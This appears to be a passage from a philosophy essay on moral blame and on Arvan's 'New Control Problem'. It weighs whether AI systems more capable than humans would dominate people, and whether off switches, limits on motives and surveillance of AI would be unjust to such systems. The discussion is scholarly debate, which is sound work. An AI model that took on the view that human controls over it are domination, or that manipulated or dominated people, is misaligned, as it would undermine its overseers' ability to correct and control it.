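The answer depends on why Tom's rate is lower. If he notices 95 letters whenever an inspector is in the room, he has the same ability as Mina and doesn't bother to use it at other times, so he is more to blame. If 60 is the best he can do, each oversight is more excusable than hers. Once he knows his record, he may still be at fault for not asking a colleague to check his files, and his manager may be at fault for continuing to give them to him.

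An overall rate can also mislead us about what an agent could have done in a particular case. Suppose the welfare system, like Mina, notices 95 letters, but the five it misses are all handwritten and it can't read handwriting. It had no chance of noticing those five, so its excellent record with the others doesn't make it blameworthy for missing them. Tom, by contrast, may read handwriting easily and miss typed letters because they bore him.

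An agent should therefore be blamed more for an oversight the more relevant ability it failed to use and the less it cared about the people affected. A more intelligent agent will often have more of that ability, and so less excuse, but that doesn't make it more of a moral agent. Similarly, a surgeon who botches an emergency operation has less excuse than a passer-by who botches the same one, but is no more of a moral agent.

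### Justice between unequals

Equal standing might not help us much if machines could do whatever they liked. Arvan considers AI systems with a human-like moral psychology, which would understand values broadly as we do but also share our selfishness and weakness of will. He thinks they would plausibly be conscious persons with rights like ours. They would be tempted to dominate us if they were far more capable than us, and we would be tempted to dominate them if we protected ourselves with off switches and controls on their motives. Arvan calls the task of preventing both kinds of domination the New Control Problem.

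Arvan thinks the problem is so hard because of what Hume and Rawls called the circumstances of justice. People can realistically expect to treat each other justly only if they have roughly similar needs and interests, and powers similar enough that nobody can dominate the rest. He suggests that dictatorships tend to fall eventually because no human is vastly superior to the others. An AI system might be able to predict and manipulate human behaviour, and to move anywhere in the world electronically.

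Arvan finds problems with each way of closing the gap. Implants that made both sides behave fairly would interfere with their freedom, and limiting AI systems' intelligence would mean deciding what abilities another person may have. Enhancing people to keep up could start an arms race. Mass surveillance of AI systems might be unjust to them.

Hume imagined a similar case in which humans had the greater power. He thought that if rational creatures lived among us but were too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment, we should treat them gently out of humanity but wouldn't strictly owe them justice. If machines took our place, we would be the weak creatures. Rawls's account of equality gives us a better answer, because he says that those who can give justice are owed it, and we would still have a sense of justice. The gap in power would then make us less likely to get justice, but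 we would still have a claim to it. Arvan's argument requires only that we would be less likely to get it, and the way people treat animals offers some support for that.

Intelligence and power are different. The most intelligent person in a prison still can't leave. A city is far more powerful than any family it deals with and employs much better lawyers, yet a family can sue it and win because the city doesn't control the judge. If many people, institutions and AI systems with different interests controlled money, weapons and computers, a large gap in ability might not become an equally large gap in power.

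Arvan can reply that courts work because judges are about as intelligent as the people they restrain. Judges could do little to restrain a system that could predict and manipulate all of them. This reply is convincing if the gap in intelligence is as large as the one between us and chimpanzees, but much less so if it is more like the one between Tom and Mina.

His argument also depends on machines sharing our temptations. The mother in Hinton's example could easily dominate her baby, but she looks after it. Arvan warns that engineers who try to remove human failings may make others worse, because people disagree about what a better human being would be like. For example, a perfectly impartial system might sacrifice a few people for the many without hesitation. That is a real risk, but a machine could be a moral agent without being selfish. Such a machine would have less reason to dominate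 us, though people might still be tempted to dominate it.
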